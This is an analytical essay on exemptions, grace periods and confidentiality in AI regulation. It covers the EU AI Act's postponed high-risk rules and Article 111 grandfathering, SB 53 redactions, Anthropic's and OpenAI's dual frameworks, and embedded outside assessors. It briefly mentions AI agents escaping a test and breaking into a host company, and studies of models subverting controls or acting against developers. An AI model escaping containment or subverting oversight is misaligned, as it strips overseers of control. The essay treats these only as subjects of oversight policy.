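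The EPA's inspector general examined the exemption system in September 2018 and found that the agency had no measures of how well its emergency decisions protected people and the environment. The agency collected relevant data with each application but did not use them for this purpose, so it could not tell whether the exemptions had caused harm, even after years of renewals. The inspector general also found significant deficiencies in the agency's online database, its draft procedures and its reports to Congress.

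A similar pattern could develop under Article 46 if an authority repeatedly extended one system's permission. The Commission would at least be notified of each authorization, and the provider would have to keep working towards a full assessment.

### Air-pollution exemptions by email

Under the Clean Air Act, the president can exempt an industrial plant from limits on hazardous air pollutants for up to two years at a time. The president must determine that the technology to meet the limit is not available and that the exemption is in the interests of national security. No president had used this power before 2025.

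In March 2025 the EPA set up an email address and invited companies to request exemptions from nine rules by the end of the month. Two trade associations, for the chemical and fuel industries, asked it to exempt all their members' affected plants. President Trump exempted dozens of coal-fired power plants in April. Later proclamations added chemical plants, facilities that sterilize medical equipment with a carcinogenic gas, and makers of iron, copper and coke. By the end of the year, the exemptions covered about 180 plants.

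The coal exemptions show how far the power had moved from emergencies. In April 2025 the president exempted plants from limits that would not take effect until July 2027. His proclamation cited a lack of commercially viable technology. Yet when the EPA adopted the limits in 2024, it found that about 93% of the coal capacity without plans to retire already met the new limit for particle pollution. In June 2025 the agency proposed repealing the 2024 limits.

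Environmental groups sued over the coal exemptions that month in the federal court in Washington, and more suits followed over sterilizers and chemical plants. The challengers argue that the technology exists and that the president exceeded his authority. Courts are usually reluctant to question a president's view of national security, but whether the technology is available is a factual question, and the EPA has published evidence on it.

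The government could respond that a plant can meet one limit but not another, and that the cost of new equipment might force some plants to close. These points could justify exempting a particular plant whose closure would threaten the power supply, but they less clearly justify exempting so many plants in such different industries within one year.

### How far judges can review a security claim

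In 2019, a World Trade Organization panel ruled on which parts of a security claim outsiders can check. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting road and rail transit of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia relied on the security exception in the main agreement on trade in goods, which lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances. These include war "or other emergency in international relations".

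Russia argued that the exception was entirely self-judged, so the panel could not review its use. The United States took a similar view. The panel disagreed and divided the claim into parts:

1. *Was there an emergency?* The panel decided this objectively. Political or economic differences alone were not enough. The situation had to involve something like armed conflict, a serious crisis or general instability.
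2. *Were essential security interests at stake?* The state could largely define these for itself, but it had to do so in good faith and explain them well enough to show that they were genuine.
3. *Could the measures plausibly protect those interests?* If so, the state could decide for itself whether they were necessary.

The panel ruled for Russia, finding that its relations with Ukraine had been an emergency since 2014 and that the transit restrictions were not implausible as a response. Later states failed this test. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, but saw no connection between that emergency and the country's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. In 2022 a panel rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because it found no emergency of the required kind. The United States rejected the finding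 and appealed to a WTO body that no longer had any members, so the ruling had no effect.

Judge Lin used a similar method, though under American law. She compared the government's stated fear of sabotage with its conduct. The government had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, kept negotiating with the company after designating it, and later discussed collaborating on its Mythos model. She concluded that this conduct was inconsistent with a genuine fear. The appeals court considered a different statute and left the secretary to weigh the risks from new technology. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it had also stressed that the country was in an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

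The panel's approach works best where the text depends on a fact that a judge can check. The air-pollution power depends on whether technology is available, and Article 5 depends on whether there is an imminent threat to life. Article 2(3) of the AI Act uses the word "exclusively", which a court could test by asking who else uses the system. The only test in the standard Hegseth wanted for military contracts is whether the use is "lawful", and a judge can apply it only if someone with the right to sue learns how the military used the model.

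## Grace periods, postponed deadlines and older systems

Emergency powers suspend rules that already apply, but lawmakers also give relief when a rule is new and the people it covers need time to prepare. They can postpone the start date for everyone, give some of those people a grace period after the rule starts, or exempt whatever existed before the rule (grandfathering), which is the only one of the three meant to last.

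Postponements and grace periods can both exempt a product permanently. If a law exempts everything on sale before its start date, postponing that date also exempts whatever goes on sale in the meantime. A grace period has the same effect if the company withdraws the product before the period ends. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The EU AI Act gave general-purpose models of that age until August 2, 2027 to comply, but Anthropic withdrew this one from its own service about a year after releasing it. DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025 and people can still download it, so the 2027 deadline still matters for R1.

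### The EU's new timetable

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, plus AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules for both groups. It passed its final votes in June 2026 and took effect in late July, less than a week before the first high-risk rules were due to start.

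| Rules | Original start | Start now | Treatment of what was already on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | Outside the Act until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk AI built into products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | The same |
| Marking AI-generated text, images, audio and video | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged | Had to comply by December 2, 2026 |
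| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged | Must comply by August 2, 2027 |

High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whatever their age.

The marking rule had an ordinary grace period of four months for generators that were on the market before August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the length as a last-minute compromise. The Commission and the Council had wanted six months and the Parliament three. The period ended days ago, so it is too early to tell how many companies met the deadline.

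Developers of general-purpose models had a second, less visible form of relief. Their duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for another year. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Office treated signatories of the Code of Practice as acting in good faith during that year, even if they had not yet kept every commitment. This was milder than a postponement because companies had to start work and could ask the regulator for help with it.

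### The missing standards

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards were late. A standard turns a broad requirement, such as adequate accuracy, into tests an engineer can run and documents they can produce. If a developer follows an official EU standard, authorities presume that the developer meets the part of the law that the standard covers.

The Commission ordered the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month companies would have had to start complying, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. The first standard, on quality management, came out in July 2026, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Digital Policy Alert records that developers could use it to claim official compliance only from October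 14. The cybersecurity standard was still a draft in mid-2026, and its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, gave a publication date in January 2027.

Several member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. The lawmakers concluded that keeping the old date would raise compliance costs too much.

Critics have attacked this reasoning from two sides. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, argues that the EU should have dealt with the lack of preparation by publishing guidance on time and funding the authorities properly. Companies have to prepare for the rules in any case, and people affected by high-risk systems now wait longer for protection. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, also criticises the delay in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). She writes that a company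 without a standard in 2026 may still lack one at the new deadline, and that qualified assessors remain scarce.

Her worst case looks less likely now that the first standard is in use. If the cybersecurity standard appears in January, developers will have almost eleven months to apply it before the first high-risk rules start. But the standards bodies have already missed one deadline by more than a year, and the law no longer adjusts to their pace. The Commission had proposed that the rules start six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the dates now in the law. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for, and chose the latest dates the proposal allowed. The rules will therefore not start sooner if the standards are ready early.

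Missing standards also don't explain the whole postponement. Standards make it easier to show compliance but aren't compulsory, and some of the postponed duties hardly need them, such as the requirement that employers tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. In January 2026, the EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency, and to keep any delay short, but lawmakers postponed the main high-risk duties together.

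### Article 111 and the moving cut-off

The postponement matters more because of Article 111, which covers older systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* prints the old and new wording together. The original text grandfathered high-risk systems that were on the market before August 2, 2026. The new text replaces that date with the date the high-risk rules start, so postponing the rules also moved the cut-off. A hiring tool launched in 2027 would have had to comply from its first day under the original law, but now it may never have to.

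Lawmakers could have delayed the start of the rules to December 2027 and kept August 2026 as the cut-off. Systems sold between the two dates would then have had a true grace period, with until December 2027 to comply. The lack of standards in 2026 is a good reason not to demand compliance that year, but a poor one for exempting a product sold in 2027 after the standards exist.

In Soares (2026), *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, warns that a hiring system sold before the new date could stay outside the law indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, says companies have the strongest incentive to rush the riskiest systems to market, because those carry the most duties. Both spoke before the final vote. Nobody appears to have documented such a rush yet, and a year of the delay remains.

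Grandfathering also affects competition. Verdict, a business technology site, describes a two-tier market in which established firms keep selling their existing systems while newcomers pay the full cost of compliance. In 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed exempting systems already on the market, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

Lawmakers gave their reasons for the exemption in the Act's *Recital 177*: legal certainty, time to adapt, and continued use of systems people depend on. A hospital that relies on software to rank emergency patients could do harm by switching it off. It may also be impossible to document years later how a developer chose its training data. These are fair points about systems already in use, but they apply less well to new sales of an old design, which Article 111 also protects.

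### How one sale protects later ones

According to the amending law, the exemption applies to a "type and model" of system, not to each copy. If a company lawfully sells one unit before the cut-off, it can keep selling more units afterwards without extra requirements or certification, as long as the design stays the same. This idea comes from the regulation of physical products, where a manufacturer of lifts, for example, shouldn't have to scrap its unsold stock because a rule changed. A software company has no such stock to lose, and it can keep making copies of an old program at almost no cost.

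The exemption ends when the system's design changes significantly. According to Recital 177, this is the same in substance as a *substantial modification*, which the Act defines as a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Learning that continues after the sale does not count as a substantial modification if the developer planned it and had it assessed in advance.

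This definition fits older systems badly because they never had a conformity assessment under the Act that could show whether a change was foreseen. One could argue that every change affecting compliance is therefore unforeseen, but a vendor could answer that its system had no compliance to affect. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, notes that general-purpose systems that people later use in high-risk ways also lack an initial assessment to compare changes against.

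Article 111 mentions only changes in design, while Recital 177 also includes changes in intended purpose. Suppose a vendor starts marketing its tool for ranking job applicants as a way to choose whom to dismiss, without changing the code. The recital suggests that the vendor must now comply, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

CERRE works through several cases using a tool that screens job applicants for a retailer. If the retailer also uses it to judge current employees, feeds it their attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. In that case the retailer itself takes on the developer's duties. The paper treats the following changes as uncertain:

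- using the tool for every job at the company instead of entry-level ones;
- retraining it periodically on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift its performance for different groups;
- changing the weight of each criterion through the tool's own settings;
- replacing the general-purpose model inside it with a newer version.

CERRE also describes a hospital where one vendor recalibrates software that scores patients' risk before surgery. A second system uses those scores to decide when to alert the nurses. The second system may then work worse even though nobody has changed it, and perhaps no single change counts as substantial. In June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial.

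### Sixteen months of AI development

The delay for stand-alone systems lasts sixteen months. In the sixteen months from November 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic released ten models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These general-purpose models are subject to separate rules, but other companies build high-risk systems on them. At that pace, a vendor could rebuild its product around a new model several times before the high-risk rules start, and the law would protect the last version on sale before the deadline.

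Consider a vendor that sells its hiring tool to one employer on December 1, 2027, the day before the deadline:

| Date | Event | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2027 | The vendor sells the first copy | No conformity assessment |
| December 2, 2027 | A rival launches a similar tool | The rival must comply in full |
| March 2028 | The vendor sells the same version to 300 more employers | Still exempt |
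| December 2028 | The vendor retrains the tool on recent applications | Uncertain |
| June 2029 | The vendor replaces the model inside it, and its rankings change markedly | Probably a significant change, so the vendor must comply |
| August 2, 2030 | A city is using an unchanged version that the vendor designed for public authorities | Vendor and city must comply |

If the vendor skips the two updates, its private customers can use the tool indefinitely. They are also exempt, because Article 111 covers everyone who operates the system, so the Act does not require an employer to assign anyone to oversee the tool's decisions. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, still apply.

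Competition may shorten the exemption in practice, because few employers will want a 2027 hiring tool in 2032. A vendor that relies on another company's hosted model must also replace that model when the supplier withdraws it. But a vendor that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can keep the design unchanged indefinitely. The exemption could then discourage improvements, including ones that make the tool fairer, because a big enough improvement would trigger the full set of duties.

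### Interim measures in Anthropic's earlier policy

Company frameworks have a related problem when a model turns out to be dangerous before its safeguards are ready. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied from October 2024 to February 2026, allowed *interim measures* in this situation. If Anthropic could not immediately put in place the stricter safeguards a model needed, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy could approve faster or simpler substitutes, provided they gave the same level of assurance. The policy's examples included blocking certain answers, switching to a weaker model for dangerous subjects and moving the model's weights to an isolated network.

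The two officials had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promised that if no interim measure was good enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security against theft, delete its weights. It said in the policy that such steps were unlikely.

Requiring an equally good substitute is a better design than a plain grace period because the level of protection stays the same while the company catches up. The EU, by contrast, offers no substitute protection for people whose job applications go through an exempt tool. Anthropic's clause did have two weaknesses: it set no time limit beyond a promise to act promptly, and Anthropic itself judged whether a substitute was equally good. Anthropic does not appear to have announced any use of the clause. When it first activated the stricter protections, in May 2025, it had them ready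 for the model's release.

### Waivers under the SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025 and not yet law, would let AI companies apply for relief from federal rules that get in the way of testing or selling a product. A company would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers and explain how it would reduce them. It would also have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours.

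The agency responsible for the rule would have 90 days to object to a waiver, with a possible extension. If it did not answer, the bill would treat silence as consent. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the programme and could overrule an agency that refused. Each waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years.

Two years is a reasonable length for an experiment, and a regulator could learn from watching it. A waiver that lasted ten years would be closer to grandfathering, given that ChatGPT is only four years old. The bill would have little direct effect on frontier safety, since few federal rules address it, but it could matter a good deal for AI in medicine, finance or aviation.

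### Older coal plants

An exemption for older equipment can last for decades, as one in American air-pollution law did. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set emission standards for new power plants and for old ones whose owners modified them. In 1977 Congress added a strict permit system that also applied only to new and modified plants. Lawmakers expected the old plants to close within a few decades, but many owners kept them running.

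A 2012 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, compared generating units that started up in or before 1978 with newer ones. In 2010 the older units produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels and emitted about 3.6 times as much sulphur dioxide per unit of electricity as the newer ones. With *s* = 0.45 and *k* = 3.6, the formula from the first section gives their share of the sulphur dioxide as 1.62 / (1.62 + 0.55), or 75%, which matches the report's figure.

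Those numbers do not show how much of the pollution the exemption caused. Old plants might have been dirtier and kept running anyway, and a trading programme for sulphur dioxide began to cover many of them in 1995. Researchers have tried to separate the effects:

- Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue studied 44 utilities from 1969 to 1983. In their 1993 paper, they estimated that stricter rules for new plants had raised the average age of utilities' equipment by about three years, or a quarter. They found no statistically significant effect on emissions from this ageing.
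- James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram (2012) looked at what happened after the government began to enforce the rule on modifications more strictly in the late 1990s. Owners invested less in the plants most at risk of losing their exemption. Emissions did not clearly change.
- Sylwia Bialek, Jack Gregory and Richard Revesz used data on individual boilers from 1985 to 2017. In *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (2022), they found that exempt boilers ran more and survived longer because of the exemption, and that this added to sulphur dioxide pollution.

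The evidence that the exemption kept old equipment in use is stronger than the evidence that it affected pollution. The later study found a clearer effect on emissions, perhaps because it covers years when many of the old plants would otherwise have closed.

Owners and regulators also fought over what counted as a modification, since the law did not count routine maintenance. In 1999 the government sued seven utilities, alleging that they had rebuilt large parts of old plants and called it maintenance. Some of the cases took more than a decade. Software changes much more often than boilers do, and the EU's term "significant change" could cause the same kind of dispute.

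### Chemicals accepted in 1976

When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, roughly 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce. The law let companies keep making them without a safety review. Companies had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before introducing a new chemical, but for existing chemicals, the EPA had to show that there was a problem.

The EPA found this very difficult. To order tests, it generally needed evidence that a chemical might be harmful, and it often lacked that evidence because nobody had done the tests. In more than three decades, it required testing of only about 200 of the original chemicals and restricted five. It tried to ban most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome option.

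Most of the 62,000 chemicals may be harmless, and companies no longer make many of them. But the law gave nobody a reason to find out which ones were dangerous. Congress changed this in 2016 by requiring the EPA to evaluate existing chemicals and setting deadlines. In 2024, 48 years after the original act, the agency banned the last type of asbestos still imported into the United States.

Regulators may also lack information when they suspect a problem with an older high-risk AI system, because its developer does not have to produce the technical documentation that the Act requires for new systems.

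### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis

A time limit can also serve as an exemption if nobody enforces it or its scope is unclear. In 2024 xAI opened a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its Grok models, and powered it partly with gas turbines on trailers, for which it had no air-pollution permit. The county health department considered a permit unnecessary because the turbines were mobile and would stay for less than 364 days.

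By the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center had counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs, and thermal images in April showed 33 of them giving off heat. The group, which opposed the project, argued that the exemption was meant for small portable engines and had never covered turbines of this size. Air tests that the city commissioned in June found no dangerous levels of the pollutants measured, but they did not include ozone, which forms from turbine emissions and was already a problem in Memphis.

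In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 permanent turbines. By then the company had trained and released models using power from turbines that had not gone through permit review.

The EPA rejected the exemption in January 2026. In a new rule, it explained that turbines, even portable ones, do not count as the mobile "nonroad" engines that the exemption covers, so their operators need the usual permits. The rule also gave temporary turbines looser emission limits for up to two years. Operators who need power quickly still get some relief, but now under written limits and with a regulator's knowledge.

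The clarification came about a year and a half after the first turbines arrived. xAI had also begun using the same approach at a second site, in Southaven, Mississippi, where state officials accepted that the turbines were temporary. The EPA's older rules for mobile engines do contain one sensible safeguard, which is that replacing an engine with another that does the same job doesn't restart the count of time on site. The EU did the opposite in Article 111, where the sale of the first unit protects all later identical units.

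### When extra time is justified

The case for extra time is strongest when a company cannot yet comply well, however much it spends, because it needs something that others have not yet produced. The late EU standards are an example, at least for duties that depend on them. A company's wish to avoid costs is a weaker reason, since those costs will be much the same later. When companies are waiting for something like a standard, lawmakers can also base the end of the extra time on when it is produced.

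The harm a delay could do also matters. Leaving AI-generated images unmarked for four months does modest harm, which is acceptable for the sake of an orderly change. With a model that could help someone build a weapon, even a few weeks might be too long, which is why Anthropic's old policy required an equivalent substitute from the start. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would not start for 18 months, and a leading developer may release ten or more models in that time.

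It is reasonable to give owners of older systems longer to comply than makers of new ones, because retrofitting a system is harder than designing it correctly from the beginning. An indefinite exemption is much harder to justify. The EU set a final date of August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities, so its lawmakers evidently thought that older systems could comply eventually. A private employer's hiring tool can do as much harm as a city's, and Article 111 gives no technical reason for treating it differently.

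## Confidentiality, and promises kept outside the enforceable document

A rule can cover a model from its first day and still be hard to enforce if outsiders cannot see what the company did. Companies can redact what they publish, and they can put their stronger promises in a document that the law does not enforce.

### What SB 53 lets companies withhold

*California SB 53* (2025) works mainly by making companies publish information, so its rules on secrecy matter. A frontier developer may redact a required document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, the developer must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted text for five years.

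The developer decides which redactions are necessary. Nobody has to approve them, and the developer does not have to send the original to the state. The Attorney General could presumably demand the original in an investigation, which seems to be the purpose of the five-year rule. A large developer that redacted too much might also face a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document". But the state would first need a reason to suspect that the redacted text mattered.

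Anyone can normally request documents from a Californian agency under the state's Public Records Act. SB 53 exempts three kinds of report:

- reports of critical safety incidents;
- large developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use;
- reports from employees who work on the risk of such incidents.

The legislature justifies the exemption by saying that releasing these reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is convincing while a security hole is open but less so years after the company has closed it, and the exemption has no expiry date.

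From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the information anonymized and aggregated. The Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports. The act requires no such report on the summaries about internal use, so the public may learn nothing from them. Incidents will also be hard to anonymize because there are so few frontier developers. An account of agents escaping a test and breaking into a company that hosts AI models would identify OpenAI, so the office may have to leave out most of the useful details.

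### When Anthropic must allow outside review

Anthropic also redacts its published Risk Reports. Its policy allows redactions for reasons including but not limited to legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Since July 2026, the policy has required Anthropic to disclose each redaction, and the company aims to give a brief reason. Anthropic must also give the full text to at least 200 employees. Before July 2026, it had promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance.

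Outside review is mandatory only if a report meets two conditions:

1. It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.
2. It is "significantly redacted", so that someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions.

Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. A report counts as significantly redacted if the chief executive, the official in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that it is, and the wording suggests that any one of them is enough. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review of any report, and it must approve the reviewers. The trust's powers are a real check, though it is part of Anthropic's own governance.

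In a mandatory review, the reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they assess whether the public redactions were justified.

Requiring both conditions makes some sense, because outsiders can check an unredacted report for themselves and a weaker model usually poses less risk. But a heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold needs no outside review, and the redactions may hide the evidence that would show whether the model is below it.

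Something close to this happened in 2026. A doubling in the pace of AI progress is one of the main tests for the automated research threshold. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the version METR read was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

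METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. After METR investigated further, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). If she is right, a significantly redacted report on these models should now trigger a mandatory review, but under the policy it does so only once Anthropic reaches the same conclusion.

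Anthropic has not so far used the trigger to keep reviewers out. It chose to let METR read private versions of its reports, apparently without being obliged to, and METR has been blunt about them. In May, METR (2026) found that the research section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, questions and framing.

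### What the outside assessors can publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can withhold from the public even when a review is unusually open. Anthropic gave METR interviews and internal data on training, computing power and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

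METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and explain where its findings depended on the redacted material. It included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. That is difficult because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

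METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, about the danger of AI agents acting against their developers, was less heavily redacted. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. The difference in redaction is probably due to the subject, since evidence of how fast a company's research is moving is also what its rivals would most like to have.

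In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and explained that it could not publish some information because criminals or competitors might use it. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

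OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors in November. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, another nonprofit research group, set out its conditions and what it expected to publish. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms for several of the assessors.

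| Assessor | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, on whether models subvert controls | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay |
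| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | The same general terms |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | The same general terms; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo also agreed not to publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against publishing an employee's mistake as a finding. But if an engineer describes a bad practice that left no written trace, OpenAI can keep the description out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report's conclusions.

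The power to delay publication can also be misused. In September OpenAI had already asked that assessors allow time for fixes before publishing their findings, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is normal practice for a flaw that attackers could exploit, and software researchers often give a company 90 days. The case for delay is weaker when the finding is that the company ignored its own monitors, because that gives attackers much less to work with, and after 90 days the model may no longer be the latest one.

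Neither company's terms let it simply suppress an unwelcome conclusion. The larger difference seems to be access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and considers the assessors credible, but says it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge.

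### Two frameworks at one company

OpenAI and Anthropic have each made this kind of division permanent by publishing one framework to satisfy the law and another with wider commitments. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for departing from its framework, so it matters which promises are in the one written for the law. The two texts are easiest to compare by what each requires once a model crosses a danger threshold.

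| Document | Role | After a model crosses a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Voluntary | At High, no release until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk; at Critical, development also halts until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Legal | No deployment above an "acceptable" level of risk without further safeguards |
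| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary | Named protections against help with chemical and biological weapons; for automated research, a list of security, monitoring and testing measures |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Legal | Risk tiers, but no binding safeguards attached to them, according to Gallagher |

The top hacking tier in the OpenAI framework that SB 53 enforces closely follows the Critical threshold in the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework, but the consequences of reaching it differ. The enforceable framework assigns no particular safeguards to the tier and does not explicitly require development to halt. It says that a model within acceptable risk may be approved for continued development, which only implies that a riskier model should not be. If OpenAI kept developing a Critical model without specifying safeguards, it would break the Preparedness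 Framework but perhaps not the enforceable one.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would also be harder to bring under the legal document, which has no table of safeguards like the one at issue. Its section on outside experts states only that OpenAI "may solicit" their input, so the company could end the embedded assessments without departing from that section.

The legal document is stronger in some respects. It covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which the Preparedness Framework stopped tracking in 2025, and it has no clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards because a rival lacks them. A prosecutor might also argue that it incorporates part of the voluntary text, since it refers readers there for details of how OpenAI approves deployments.

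In both company pairs, the voluntary promises have some legal weight even though they are outside the enforceable framework. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever those statements appear. If a company said it was following its voluntary framework while knowingly ignoring it, the state could sue. But the company could openly abandon the promise without making a false statement.

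### The Midas Project's criticism and the companies' reasons

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, calls Anthropic's pair of documents a "dual-track system". Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but just before the law took effect it published a separate framework that she describes as significantly thinner than its existing policy. She argues that if the most safety-conscious company treats a binding law as an exercise in minimizing its commitments, others will do the same. She thinks an independent audit would not help much, because a company would easily pass one against a document designed to be easy to follow.

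The companies give more ordinary reasons for keeping separate documents. Anthropic wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to focus on the worst risks rather than every legal obligation. The policy uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, far above the threshold in SB 53. OpenAI (2026) says its second framework applies the relevant parts of the first to specific regulatory obligations.

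These are good reasons to write a second document, but they do not explain why it should omit safeguards that are in the first. Where the two cover the same risk, a company could repeat its existing protections in the legal text.

A better defence is that enforceable text will always be more cautious. If breaking a promise can lead to a lawsuit, a company's lawyers will remove every promise the company might fail to keep. A law that forced companies to combine their two frameworks could then leave the public with only the cautious one. For example, American regulators can treat a broken promise in a privacy policy as deception, and many companies have responded by promising very little.

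This argument is convincing for ambitious goals. Anthropic's separate roadmap sets targets that the company says it may miss, and it would be a pity if fear of a penalty stopped it from publishing them. The argument is much weaker for protections the company already runs. Anthropic promises unconditionally to maintain its existing safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons, so putting that promise in the legal framework should add little risk. SB 53 also lets companies amend their frameworks. The maximum fine alone is too small to explain much caution, though a public lawsuit would hurt a company more.

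### Secret ingredients in hydraulic fracturing

Researchers can measure how often American oil and gas companies claim trade secrets in safety disclosures. In hydraulic fracturing, a company pumps water, sand and chemicals into a well at high pressure to crack the rock. Some of the chemicals are toxic, and people nearby worried about their drinking water. Since 2011 companies have listed the ingredients for each well on the website FracFocus, and many states require this. But a company can generally withhold an ingredient's identity by calling it a trade secret.

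The Environmental Protection Agency examined more than 39,000 of these forms from January 2011 to February 2013. Companies had withheld 11% of the ingredient entries, and at least one entry on more than 70% of the forms. Kate Konschnik and Archana Dayalu then compiled 96,449 forms, filed between March 2011 and April 2015, into a database. In a 2016 paper in *Energy Policy*, they reported that companies had withheld 16.5% of the entries. Withholding had therefore become more common as disclosure became routine.

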